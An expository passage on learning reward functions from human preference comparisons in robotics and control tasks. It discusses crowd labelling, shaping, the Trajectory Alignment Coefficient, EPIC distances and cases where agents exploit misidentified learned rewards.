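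In a short clip, Φ is usually not zero at the end, so the added terms can reverse the order of two clips. A person who judges by the shaped reward will then contradict the partial return on some pairs, even though both favour the same policy over whole episodes. Judging by regret is a special case. If Φ is V\*, the best total still available, and actions have predictable results, the shaped reward for a step is

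r + V\*(next state) − V\*(current state) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s),

which is that step's regret with the sign reversed. People who judge by regret therefore give labels that fit a well-shaped version of the same reward. An agent trained on these labels could earn a high return even if the agreement rate on clips were low.

It is uncertain whether this happened on the Ant, because the human result comes from a single run. A synthetic labeller that followed the same rule, upright first and then speed, would have tested this. The fitting procedure can also shape a reward without human help. Agents trained with 1,400 synthetic labels did slightly better than those trained on the environment's reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward gives credit to all behaviour that usually comes before a high reward. Each label covers 15 to 60 steps, so the network has to assign credit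 among them, and a crouch that regularly precedes a jump may receive some.

The researchers saw a clearer case of human shaping in Enduro, a racing video game in which an agent that explores at random rarely passes another car. Labellers tended to reward any progress towards passing one, and the agent trained on their choices outscored an agent trained on the game's own points.

Learned human rewards can also supplement a task's reward instead of replacing it. In a simulation of off-road driving, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on

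reward = task reward + λ × learned human reward.

The human reward came from 350 comparisons of drives with the same start, goal and obstacles. Labellers also ticked reasons for their choice, such as safe clearance or a smoother path, and the network learned to predict both the choice and the reasons. With λ = 0.2, the agent reached the goal without a collision in 77.5% of runs, compared with 67.5% for the task reward alone. The task reward already included a large bonus for reaching the goal and penalties for collisions and for coming close to obstacles, so the human reward seems to have helped the agent do what the task reward already encouraged.

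The improvement could be due to chance. The evaluation used 30 runs across four scenes, and even if each scene had 30 runs, a ten-point gap would be less than two standard errors. This human reward also lacks the form that leaves the best policy unchanged. An agent may learn to keep well away from obstacles even where the task reward favours a shortcut, and its task return would then fall because it had learned what people wanted.

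### Crowd labels filtered against expert labels

*Uni-RLHF* (2024) tested human labels on a larger scale. Its researchers hired about 100 crowd workers aged 18 to 45, none with experience in reinforcement learning or robotics research. The workers compared 2,000 pairs of clips for each of nine datasets, which contain recordings of the Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, each at three mixtures of quality. Each clip had 200 steps and lasted four seconds at 50 frames per second.

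The instructions for all three robots ranked a steady gait above distance travelled. A robot moving normally counted as better than one about to fall, and the Walker2d instructions added that this held even if the other had travelled further. Workers compared distances when both robots were steady. This ordering matters most for the HalfCheetah, whose reward has no term for staying upright.

To reduce noise, the researchers labelled a small set of pairs themselves and discarded crowd labels that matched theirs too rarely. They also gave workers five examples with explanations and improved the task descriptions when they noticed common problems. In a trial on a simulated left turn in traffic, both the examples and the filter raised agreement with the experts, which reached 98%. They don't report agreement for the walking robots, and an unsteady gait is probably harder to recognise than a collision.

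Filtering workers by their agreement with experts removes careless answers, but it can also remove people who understood the task and preferred different behaviour. Suppose 80 of 100 workers follow the experts' rule and match the experts on 90% of the test pairs, while the other 20 care only about speed and match on 65%. A threshold of 75% excludes all 20, and the remaining labels look nearly unanimous. These labels show how people choose when they apply the experts' criterion well, but they can't be used to estimate how many people share that criterion.

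The filter's effect on agreement with the return depends on what the experts value. If they favour the robot that goes further, the filter brings the labels closer to the return, but if they mark down fast, unsteady robots, it can move the labels further away. Bakshi and Bose found that the Hopper labels in this collection match the return on only 64% of pairs. Because these labels had already been filtered for accuracy, carelessness is a less convincing explanation for the mismatches than it would be for raw crowd labels.

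### The same labels with different learning algorithms

The researchers then used the labels to train agents offline, from the recordings alone. They fitted rewards to both the crowd labels and synthetic labels, using either a simple network that scores each step separately or a transformer modelled on the Preference Transformer. They trained agents on each reward with three algorithms, IQL, CQL and TD3BC. The table gives the average environment return over the nine datasets, scaled so that a random agent scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

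| Algorithm | Task reward | Synthetic labels, simple network | Crowd labels, simple network | Synthetic labels, transformer | Crowd labels, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 82 | 74 | 73 | 70 | 69 |
| CQL | 78 | 51 | 50 | 52 | 56 |
| TD3BC | 76 | 75 | 52 | 63 | 72 |

With IQL and the simple network, agents scored 73.3 when trained on crowd labels, 73.7 on synthetic labels and 81.6 on the task reward. Each dataset had only three runs, and the spread between runs makes the 0.4-point difference uncertain by about three points either way. The synthetic labels contain no human opinion, so nearly all of the eight-point loss relative to the task reward must come from learning a reward through comparisons.

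The pattern is even clearer with CQL. With the simple network, its agents lost 28 points when trained on crowd labels and 27 when trained on synthetic labels, so the loss with crowd labels is not strong evidence that people value something other than the return.

With the simple network, TD3BC scored 23 points lower using crowd labels than using synthetic ones, but with the transformer it scored 8 points higher. Both experiments used the same labels, so people's preferences did not change between them. The figure of 76 for the task reward may also be wrong, since the three Walker2d scores it includes are identical to those listed for IQL.

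Scores on a single dataset can differ even more than the averages do. On one Hopper dataset, IQL agents with crowd labels scored 87 when the reward came from the simple network and 23 when it came from the transformer. With synthetic labels, the scores were 70 and 64.

The agents' scores do not depend simply on how often the labels agree with the return on pairs either. Crowd labels matched the return more often on the HalfCheetah than on the Hopper. But with IQL and the simple network, agents trained on crowd labels scored slightly lower than those trained on synthetic labels on the HalfCheetah (57.4 against 60.7) and about the same on the Hopper (77.4 against 76.5).

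One reason may be that offline algorithms keep an agent close to the behaviour in its recordings. Every IQL agent in the table that was trained on the medium-quality HalfCheetah recordings scored between 43 and 48, whatever its reward. A control agent trained on a meaningless reward would show how much of each score comes from the recordings alone, but the benchmark does not include one.

*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) introduces DPPO, a method that removes one possible source of error, the reward network. DPPO moves a policy's actions towards those in the clips people prefer and away from those in the others. The researchers trained agents with DPPO and with the Preference Transformer followed by either IQL or CQL, using human labels and then scripted ones. DPPO and the IQL version each scored about the same with both kinds of label, but the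 CQL version did much worse with scripted labels.

They conclude that human and scripted labels have different characteristics and that researchers should not treat them as interchangeable. The CQL result supports this but also shows that a perfect match with the return does not guarantee a high score. In *Uni-RLHF*, CQL with a transformer also did better with crowd labels than with synthetic ones, but by only four points. Neither study shows which property of the human labels helped.

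Agents trained on human labels sometimes earned higher returns than agents trained on the task reward. On two datasets in which a robotic hand turns a pen, DPPO averaged 76 with human labels, while IQL and CQL averaged 53 and 43 with the task reward. Because the algorithms also differed, this doesn't show that human labels are a better guide to turning a pen than the task reward. The researchers suspect that IQL and CQL struggle because the hand has 24 controls, compared with three to nine for the other robots they tested. DPPO doesn't use the estimates of future reward that those algorithms rely on.

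The score can also be faulty. The 2023 paper leaves out AntMaze because of a bug in the benchmark's simulator. In the recordings, each episode has a new random goal, but the simulator always uses the same one. After the researchers corrected this, an IQL agent's score in one maze fell from 62 to 1.5. The original score had mostly measured how well the agent reached one fixed goal, which was not the task in its recordings.

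### Choosing between finished agents

Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *ICPL*, asked people to compare trained agents instead of random clips. A large language model writes six reward functions in code, and the researchers train an agent on each. A person watches a video of every agent and picks the best and the worst. The model then receives the reward functions for those two agents, along with data from training, and writes six new ones. After five rounds, the person chooses among the best agents from each round. All these choices together amount to 49 comparisons.

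Yu and colleagues ran this procedure with volunteers and with a program that picked agents by the task's own score. As a baseline, they had the model write the same number of formulas without feedback. The last column, which is not from the paper, gives the volunteers' improvement over the baseline as a share of the program's.

| Task | No feedback | Program chooses | Volunteers choose | Share of improvement |
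|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | −0.041 | −0.020 | −0.018 | 106% |
| Ant | 9.35 | 12.04 | 11.14 | 67% |
| Humanoid | 8.31 | 9.23 | 8.39 | 9% |
| Shadow robotic hand | 9.48 | 13.23 | 10.74 | 34% |
| Allegro robotic hand | 23.88 | 25.03 | 24.13 | 22% |

The volunteers' best score beat the baseline on every task, but usually by less than the program's did. These percentages are very uncertain because each score is the best of several experiments, and the standard deviations are often larger than the improvements. The volunteers also used a newer language model, GPT-4o, than the program did, so the two columns differ in more than who made the choices.

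Some of the shortfall may come from the limits of what people can see in a video. Yu and colleagues excluded a task in which a robot dog follows random commands because people could not tell from the videos whether it was obeying. Speed can also be hard to judge. If one humanoid runs at 5.5 metres per second and another runs at 5 but takes quicker steps, a volunteer looking for the fastest runner may choose the slower one and pass over the agent with the highest score. Such a mistake does more harm here than in a set of 700 labels, because the model bases the next six formulas on the choice.

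### Behaviours that no formula scored

When a behaviour has no reward formula, someone has to judge the result by eye. Christiano and colleagues did this after training the Hopper to do backflips and the Half-Cheetah to move forward on one leg, the latter with 800 comparisons in under an hour. The researchers gave all the feedback themselves. Their evidence is a set of videos and their own statement that the Hopper consistently flips, lands upright and repeats. A backflip is easy to recognise, so the videos are good evidence that the agent can do one. They are weaker evidence of how reliably it does so, because the paper gives no count of failed attempts.

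*Uni-RLHF* later taught a walking robot to do repeated front flips with only 200 comparisons, and again offered videos as evidence. It used a stricter test for how human a robot's walk looks, which is a less obvious quality. It trained an agent whose walk could be made more human or less human on request, and showed five people three of its walks without saying which was which. All five correctly picked the most human walk, which would happen by chance once in 243 trials, and four correctly picked the least human. This is reasonable evidence that the agent had learned something people could recognise, although it rests on three clips.

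Yu and colleagues tried to make a humanoid jump like a person. It often lifted one leg and pushed off with the other, which got it off the ground but looked odd. In the first round, the volunteer rejected this jump and chose an agent that seemed to be trying to jump with both legs but never left the ground. A score for clearing the ground would have been higher for the one-legged jump. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the humanoid was bending both legs and lowering its upper body before it jumped. Of 20 other volunteers, 17 preferred its jump to the best one produced without feedback.

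If the volunteers had no preference, a majority this large in favour of the trained jump would occur about once in 800 trials. But all 20 compared the same two videos, so the vote shows only that people preferred this particular jump. To show that the method usually produces better jumps, the researchers would have to repeat the training and have people judge the results of each run.

### Worse learning or a different goal

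An agent with a low return may have learned poorly, or it may have learned something other than what the return measures. In the experiments with DPPO, for example, a competing method, the Preference Transformer with IQL, produced a hopper that stood still when trained on 200 human labels. The labelling guidelines valued balance and marked down falls, but the labellers also wanted the hopper to move forward, and the paper mentions this failure only at that dataset size. It is therefore more likely that the network learned only part of what the labellers wanted, rewarding staying up but not covering distance. The low return would also fit an agent that had learned exactly what they wanted, and only the guidelines and the results with other amounts of data help to decide between the two explanations.

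Training agents with different numbers of labels can partly separate the two causes. Suppose an agent trained on 500 human labels scores 20 points below one trained on the task reward. If the whole gap comes from random error that shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, the gap should fall to 10 points with 2,000 labels. If it falls only to 16, random error accounted for 8 of the 20 points, and the other 12 will remain however many labels are added. Those 12 points could come from different values, a misperception that labellers share, or a learning method that models their choices incorrectly. Christiano and colleagues varied only the number of synthetic labels, so their results can't be used to make this calculation for human labels.

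Scoring agents by something other than the reward formula can also help. *Uni-RLHF* uses a hand-written reward for three driving tasks, with eight components including progress, collisions, lane changes and time, but judges the agents by how often they succeed. On the left turn, agents trained on crowd labels succeeded in 70% of trials, compared with 53% for the task reward and 52% for synthetic labels derived from it. In one example, the crowd-trained car waited behind a stopped vehicle, while the car trained on the task reward ran into it. Waiting loses points at every step under this formula, so a cautious driver can get a lower return even when both cars complete the trip. On the other two tasks, agents trained on the task reward succeeded more often, by 71% to 62% and by 85% to 80%.

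## Using human judgements to test a reward function

An agent's return depends both on the reward it was trained on and on how well it learned, so it tests the reward only indirectly. A researcher can test the reward more directly, without training an agent, by asking people to compare recorded trajectories in pairs, then checking which trajectory in each pair has the higher environment return and which has the higher learned return (the sum of the learned rewards). These judgements must not be among the labels used to train the learned reward.

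*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave et al., 2020) gives another reason for testing rewards directly. Suppose a person prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. An agent trained on it will still go to A and look perfect. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent will go to C, the worst outcome. Asking people to compare B and C would expose the error earlier.

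### Three verdicts on each pair

The table shows four invented pairs of whole Hopper episodes. Only the order of the learned returns matters, because their scale is arbitrary.

| Trajectory A | Trajectory B | Environment return, A / B | Learned return, A / B | People prefer | Learned reward sides with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hops steadily | falls after 200 steps | 3,000 / 600 | 50 / 9 | A | both |
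| stands still | covers 4.8 metres, then falls | 1,000 / 900 | 11 / 16 | B | people |
| hops fast, lands unsteadily | hops steadily | 3,400 / 3,000 | 56 / 50 | B | the return |
| hops steadily | jumps high on the spot | 3,000 / 1,000 | 50 / 62 | A | neither |

When human judgements, the return and the learned reward all rank a pair the same way, as with the early fall, the pair provides no evidence about whether the learned reward follows people or the return.

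On the pair with the motionless hopper, the learned reward agrees with people and disagrees with the return. This suggests that the network learned to give distance more weight than the formula does, and that the formula may be wrong about such cases. It isn't proof, because the training labellers and the new judges may have misread the videos in the same way.

For the unsteady hopper, the learned reward agrees with the return and disagrees with the new human judgements. The people who labelled the training data may have cared more about speed than the new judges did, or their instructions may have restated the environment's reward formula. The new judges may also have made a mistake. Fitting a network to hundreds of labels averages out many labelling errors, but a single new judgement can be wrong, so several people should judge such a pair before anyone concludes that the learned reward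 is at fault.

The high jumper is the clearest sign that reward learning failed, because the learned reward disagrees with both the human judgements and the environment return. High jumps may usually have accompanied forward movement in the training clips, and the network may have learned to reward height.

### Which pairs are informative

Suppose a researcher sorts 100 pairs in this way and finds no ties:

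| Learned reward sides with | Pairs |
|---|---|
| both people and the return | 70 |
| people against the return | 15 |
| the return against people | 5 |
| neither | 10 |

Human judgements match the return on 80 of the 100 pairs. The learned reward matches human judgements on 85 pairs and the return on 75. Only the 20 pairs where human judgements and the return differ help show which the learned reward matches more closely, because on the other 80 it matches both or neither. Of the 20, it matches human judgements on 15. If it were equally likely to match either, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

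These 20 pairs also help to show whether people disagree with the return because of their values or through carelessness. A reward function cannot predict when a new judge will press the wrong key. If people disagreed with the return only through independent slips, a learned reward that was right more often than not would agree with the return on most of these pairs. If it agrees with the new judges instead, their disagreements with the return probably include a consistent pattern that the network also learned from the training labels.

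Only the 25 pairs on which the learned reward and the return differ can show which of them better predicts people's choices. People agree with the learned reward on 15 of these pairs and with the return on 10. If they were equally likely to agree with either, a split at least this uneven would occur about 42% of the time. The researcher would have fair evidence that the learned reward reflects people's departures from the formula, but little evidence that it predicts their choices better than the return does, because its own errors offset most of what it gains by reflecting those departures.

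A program can quickly compute both returns for thousands of pairs and show people only the pairs that the two returns rank differently. In this example, 25 judgements would then be enough for the comparison that otherwise took 100. But this selection leaves out the five pairs on which the learned reward and the return both disagree with the human judgements, so the researcher would also need people to judge a random sample of the remaining pairs.

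### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, condense such comparisons into one number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC). It is 1 if a reward function orders every pair as the person does and −1 if it reverses every pair. The formula is Kendall's tau-b, a rank correlation from 1945 that allows for ties:

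TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)).

P is the number of concordant pairs, which the person and the reward function rank in the same order, and Q is the number of discordant pairs, which they rank in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs that only the reward function ties, and Y₀ is the number that only the person ties.

With 6 concordant pairs, 2 discordant pairs and 2 pairs that only the person calls a tie, TAC = (6 − 2) / √(8 × 10) = 0.45. The agreement rate is 60% if ties count as disagreements and 75% if they are left out. Without ties, the TAC is twice the agreement rate minus 1. In the example with 100 pairs, the return would therefore have a TAC of 0.60 with people, and the learned reward would have a TAC of 0.70.

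A reward function that outputs decimals almost never produces a tie, so every tie in a person's judgements lowers the highest possible TAC. If the person ties a share t of the pairs and the reward function orders all the others as the person does, the TAC is √(1 − t). That is 0.92 with 15% ties and 0.55 with 70% ties. Roughly 70% of the judgements in Bakshi and Bose's comparisons of robot plans were ties.

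The TAC can also handle uncertain outcomes. Muslimani and colleagues give the example of a car that earns 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes otherwise has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. A person would probably rather leave the car parked. If so, the two rankings of these four options (the three outcomes and the policy) agree on five of the six pairs, for a TAC of 0.67. A crash penalty above 90 would correct the remaining pair. But the TAC weights all pairs equally, so a reward function whose only error among four options was to swap two almost identical drives would also score 0.67.

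### When the score stays the same

Some changes to a reward function leave the best policy unchanged, and a useful measure should ignore them. The 2025 paper proves that the TAC ignores positive scaling, adding a constant to every reward, and potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state). The proofs assume that trajectories never end and that later rewards count for less.

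Under these assumptions, adding a constant β to the reward at every step adds β / (1 − γ) to every return, so it cannot change their order. On the Hopper, however, a fall ends the episode. Removing the survival bonus would therefore rank the hopper that falls after 300 steps above the one that stands still, which could change the TAC.

For shaping, the trajectories in each pair must also start from the same state, or at least from the same distribution of states. Shaping subtracts Φ(first state) from each return, so if the starting states differ, some choices of Φ can reverse the order of the returns. Randomly chosen clips do not meet this condition.

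### Choosing a reward function with the TAC

The 2025 paper tested whether the TAC helps practitioners. Eleven people with experience in reinforcement learning worked on Hungry-Thirsty, a 4 × 4 grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's goal is to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without hunger, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Participants saw 12 trajectories in a ranking that supposedly came from a domain expert. In each of three conditions, they then chose four times between two reward functions, the better of which trained agents to spend more time without hunger.

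| What participants saw | Better reward function chosen | Workload, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.2 |
| Also the TAC | 93% | 2.0 |
| Also the TAC and a plot of the rankings | 95% | 1.8 |

Both improvements over the first condition were statistically significant. However, the "expert" ranking came from the time each agent spent without hunger, the same measure that decided which reward function was better. The study shows that practitioners can use the TAC well, but it provides no evidence about how people judge trajectories. Most of the choices were also lopsided. In 11 of the 12 pairs of reward functions, agents trained on the worse one averaged fewer than two steps without hunger, compared with about 30 to 52 for agents trained on the better one.

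The researchers also tested how many trajectories are needed to estimate the TAC. They computed it for 54 reward functions from small samples and compared the results with those from 1,200 trajectories. The average rank correlation was 0.83 for samples of 12 trajectories and 0.93 for samples of 25. They had deliberately mixed trajectories with low, medium and high scores, so the correlations would probably be lower for trajectories of similar quality.

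### Tuning rewards for a lander

A sequel, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used real human judgements and a continuous control task, Lunar Lander. A vehicle has to land between two flags, and its reward combines eight features, such as speed, tilt and engine use. One of the researchers, serving as the expert, compared 148 pairs of videos without seeing any rewards. Eleven practitioners then watched 15 of these pairs and adjusted the weights on the eight features to match the expert's choices. All eleven saw the returns that their weights gave to each trajectory, and six also saw the TAC.

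Agents trained on the final weights landed on the pad in 63% of trials if the practitioner had seen the TAC and in 20% if not (p = 0.04). Those who saw it also reported a workload about 30% lower. With only five and six people per group, a single participant moves these averages a lot, and the individual results are more informative:

| TAC of the final weights | Saw the TAC while tuning | Landings on the pad |
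|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | no | 0% |
| 0.41 | no | 0% |
| 0.42 | yes | 0% |
| 0.61 | no | 0% |
| 0.62 | yes | 100% |
| 0.64 | no | 99% |
| 0.68 | no | 0% |
| 0.73 | yes | 17% |
| 0.75 | yes | 60% |
| 0.76 | yes | 100% |
| 0.81 | yes | 99% |

The tau-b between the two columns is 0.51, so a higher TAC usually went with more landings, but not reliably. Weights with a TAC of 0.62 produced an agent that always landed on the pad, while weights with a TAC of 0.68 produced one that never did. The participant with a TAC of 0.73 rewarded safe landings and gave every other feature a weight of zero. This reward function agrees fairly well with how people rank finished trajectories, but an agent that seldom lands by accident receives almost no reward to learn from.

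### The TAC as a training loss

Practitioners adjusted their weights 44 times on average with the TAC and 50 times without it. To avoid this labour, Muslimani and colleagues turned the TAC into a loss from which a network can learn. The TAC itself is unsuitable because it changes only when a pair switches order, so they replaced it with a smooth version, Soft-TAC:

loss = 1 − average of y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂)).

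G₁ and G₂ are the learned returns of the two trajectories, and y is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 if they preferred the second. α controls how sharply the curve rises and was set to 1 in the experiments.

Soft-TAC differs from the usual cross-entropy loss mainly in how it treats labels that the network confidently contradicts. If the learned returns contradict a label by a difference of 3, the gradient of the loss with respect to that difference has a magnitude of 0.95 under cross-entropy but 0.01 under Soft-TAC. The smaller gradient helps if the label is a mistake and hurts if it is a rare but correct judgement. The researchers prove that, as α grows, wrong labels do not change which reward function is best, provided every pair has less than a 50% chance of a wrong label and some available reward function fits all the correct ones. A misperception that most judges share would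 violate the first condition.

| Task and score | Cross-entropy | Soft-TAC | Environment reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, landings on the pad | 50% | 70% | 100% |
| Reacher, return | −30.6 | −23.3 | −3.5 |
| Hopper, return | 991 | 1,011 | 2,540 |

The labels came from six people who had each rated between 113 and 157 trajectories, and the researchers converted these ratings into pairs. None of the differences between the two losses is statistically significant. On the Hopper, both fell far short of the environment reward. A hopper earns a return of about 1,000 by standing still, but one that moves and then falls can earn the same. The researchers scored these agents only by their return, so we don't know whether the six raters would have liked them. Asking the raters to compare the agents' trajectories would show whether the shortfall came from their preferences or from the learning.

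The researchers also trained agents to drive in Gran Turismo 7, a racing simulator. Experts ranked videos of races from most aggressive to most timid, which produced 118 pairs. With Soft-TAC, agents trained to be aggressive collided more, left the track more often and tried to overtake more often than those trained to be timid. The preferences therefore changed the driving as intended. A blind comparison by people would test whether the driving also looks aggressive or timid. The TAC on the training labels cannot replace this comparison, because Soft-TAC was designed to raise TAC.

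### Distances from a known reward

Other measures compare a learned reward with a reference reward instead of with human judgements. Gleave and colleagues designed one, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), that ignores scale and potential-based shaping because neither changes which policy is best. A reward for reaching a goal is therefore at distance 0 from twice that reward, and from a shaped version that also gives credit for getting closer.

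To compute EPIC, a researcher chooses a set of transitions, each consisting of a state s, an action a and a next state s′. The next step removes any shaping from both reward functions:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

S, S′ and A are randomly drawn states and actions, and E is the average over them. If shaping has added γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, the first term in the brackets subtracts γΦ(s′) again and the second adds Φ(s) back. The remaining averages of Φ cancel if S and S′ come from the same distribution. If not, they leave a constant, as *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) shows. The constant does no harm, because the final step uses the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards:

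EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

Gleave and colleagues tested a measure of distance between reward functions in a maze where a point has to get around a wall to reach a goal. A reward learned from synthetic comparisons was at distance 0.07 from the true reward, and agents trained on it earned −5.6, close to the −5.2 earned by agents trained on the true reward. Two rewards learned by another method were at distances 0.57 and 0.78, and agents trained on them earned about −27 and −31.

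The result also depends on the chosen transitions. The researchers built a reward function with a false goal in a place that random exploration seldom reaches. The distance between this function and the true reward was 0.02 on transitions from a random policy, but 0.40 on a mixture of random and expert behaviour. Agents trained on the function had a return of −30.

Later papers found further weaknesses in EPIC. Removing the shaping requires the learned reward for transitions between arbitrary states, such as a hopper that is upright at one step and flat on the ground at the next. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a network gives inaccurate values for such transitions if it was not trained on them. A measure is "sound" if a small distance guarantees a small loss relative to the range of possible returns, and *STARC* (2023) proves that no measure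 built like EPIC is sound. Gleave and colleagues had proved a limit on the loss, but that limit depends on the size of the rewards, which can be large even if all policies earn nearly the same return.

These distances cannot show whether the reference reward is right. A distance of 0.4 between a learned reward and the Hopper formula is the same whichever of them misrepresents what people want. A learned reward that perfectly captured people's dislike of unsteady landings would score worse for doing so. Where no true reward is known, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing many learned rewards and placing more trust in those that form a large cluster. But rewards trained on the same labels may cluster because they share the labels' errors. EPIC can show that two reward functions differ in more than scale and shaping, and people can then judge trajectories that the two rank differently.

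### Testing hand-written rewards on clear cases

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) tested hand-written reward functions from published self-driving research against human orderings of trajectories. For nine of the functions, they could estimate the return of a car that crashes halfway to its destination and of one that stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher return, contrary to the human ordering.

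The researchers assumed that people would prefer the parked car, without asking anyone. This is reasonable for such an extreme pair, and it avoids the errors people make when judging close pairs. However, the test detects only large faults in a reward function.

A finer version measures how much risk a reward function accepts. It looks for the probability of success p at which driving and staying parked have equal value:

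G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash).

With the returns of 0, 10 and −50 from the earlier example, p is 5/6, or five successful trips for every crash. If each trip is 10 kilometres long and crashes happen halfway, this reward function ranks driving above parking when the car covers more than 55 kilometres per crash. Even the strictest of the nine published reward functions would rank driving above parking for a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.

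One defence of lenient rewards is that a heavy crash penalty may teach an agent never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with a light penalty and raise it to its proper value during training.

The same kind of test would work on the Hopper. A hopper that falls loses 1 point of survival bonus for each remaining step, and it gains 125 points for each metre it travels. One that falls after 300 steps must have covered 5.6 metres to match the return of one that stands still for all 1,000. Researchers could show people hoppers that fall after travelling various distances and ask at what distance they start to prefer the hopper that fell to the one that stood still. If most people switch at 2 metres, the survival bonus is too large to represent their preferences.

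### People compare finished policies

People can also judge the behaviour a reward produces. In *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023) first trained simulated robot hands on tasks such as catching objects and opening a bottle. Five labellers then compared videos by how human the movements looked, with 1,000 judgements in each of four rounds. The researchers added a reward learned from these judgements to the task reward and continued training.

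In 500 final comparisons, the labellers found the tuned policies more human-like in 35.7% of cases and the original ones in 13.4%, and were unsure about the other 50.9%. Yet the average success rate on these tasks fell from 55% to 47%. On four tasks not used to train the reward, the labellers found the tuned policies more human-like in 24.9% of cases and the original ones in 13.0%, while success hardly changed (47% against 48%).

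The result shows that a policy can improve by the criterion people were given while getting worse by the task's own measure. The drop in success does not mean that the labellers preferred failure, because they were asked about human likeness. Someone asked which hands they would rather use might have cared more about a dropped object than a twisted finger.

The five labellers had also supplied the training labels, so the comparison shows that the reward captured their taste but doesn't test whether other people share it. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem because the 20 volunteers who judged their humanoid's jump had not guided its training.

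### Conditions for a fair test

A fair test of a learned reward needs judges who did not supply its training labels. If the original labellers happen to like high jumps, the reward will learn that preference, and the same people will then agree with it. Comparing the reward with both groups' judgements on new pairs of trajectories would show how much this matters. If the reward matches the original labellers on 88% of pairs and equally consistent new judges on 78%, the difference probably reflects the original labellers' particular tastes.

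The judges should see whole trajectories from the same starting state as well as clips, because people who judge by regret can prefer the clip with the lower partial return even when they have the same reward function in mind. Comparing whole trajectories of different lengths also tests the size of a constant per-step bonus, which adds the same amount to every clip of equal length. Clips are still useful for finding the moment when a person's judgement starts to differ from the reward function.

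The judges' instructions should describe the task without restating either reward. Judges who read the training labellers' guidelines, for example, will tend to agree with the learned reward. A question such as "Which robot is better at hopping forward?" lets judges decide how much a stumble matters. If this seems too vague, a researcher could give half the judges more detailed instructions and measure how much the two groups' answers differ.

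Finally, the researcher has to measure how often the judges agree with one another, because this limits how well any reward function can match them. If two judges agree on 80% of pairs and make independent mistakes at the same rate on every pair, each is right about 89% of the time. Even a perfect reward function would therefore match a single judge on only about 89% of pairs, and a learned reward that reaches 86% is close to the limit. If the judges agree on only 60% of pairs, the limit is about 72%. This calculation assumes that the judges all use the same criteria. If some consistently choose speed and others a steady gait, no reward function can fully match both groups, and a separate TAC for each is more informative than an average.

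## Whether agreement holds once a learned reward is optimised

A learned reward that agrees with new judges on 86% of recorded pairs can still mislead an agent, because training pushes the agent towards whatever the reward scores highest, including movements that nobody has judged.

Suppose the faster hoppers in a set of Hopper clips also lean further forward. A network can then predict the labels by rewarding the lean. It will also rank new pairs from the same recordings correctly, because lean and speed rise together in those too. But an agent that maximises this reward will lean further until it falls.

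In an ablation of their method, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward network only on pairs collected at the start of training. This version performed poorly on the simulated robots, with 700 synthetic labels and five runs. The agent's behaviour kept changing after the labelling stopped, and the network had captured only part of the true reward. According to the paper, maximising that part can lead to "bizarre behavior". In the video game Pong, for example, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. Because the labels were synthetic, human error and taste did not affect the result.

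### High accuracy on test pairs

Agreement can break down for reasons other than too few labels or labels from too early in training. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) gave their networks 52,326 synthetic comparisons of trajectories that ranged from expert to random, along with all the information needed to work out the true reward. They measured accuracy on 1,770 pairs of new trajectories from the same source, then trained agents on the learned rewards.

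| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success of agents trained on the learned reward | Success of agents trained on the true reward | Learned return of the two kinds of agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 45.0 / 3.4 |
| Feeding a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | 277 / 124 |
| Scratching a person's itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | 16.6 / 10.3 |

The last column shows that the agents trained on the learned rewards collected more learned reward than agents that could do the task, so the fault was in the rewards rather than in the training.

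On the Reacher, the arm folded up and spun. In the recordings, faster rotation was associated with slightly higher reward, so the network gave rotation a small positive weight. The spinning arm rotated far faster than any recorded one, so even this small weight produced a large reward. In the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in most recordings. The network rewarded the signed gap between spoon and mouth instead of its size, so the learned reward kept rising as the robot carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

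Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved the Reacher agents. It did not help with feeding, where the network had misused a relevant input.

HalfCheetah was a partial exception. Its true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward network received as an input. With 780 comparisons, the learned reward still scored a poor agent above the expert, but with 52,326 it put the expert well ahead (816 against 191). The agent trained on this second reward still did badly, which Tien and colleagues attribute to the agent's training.

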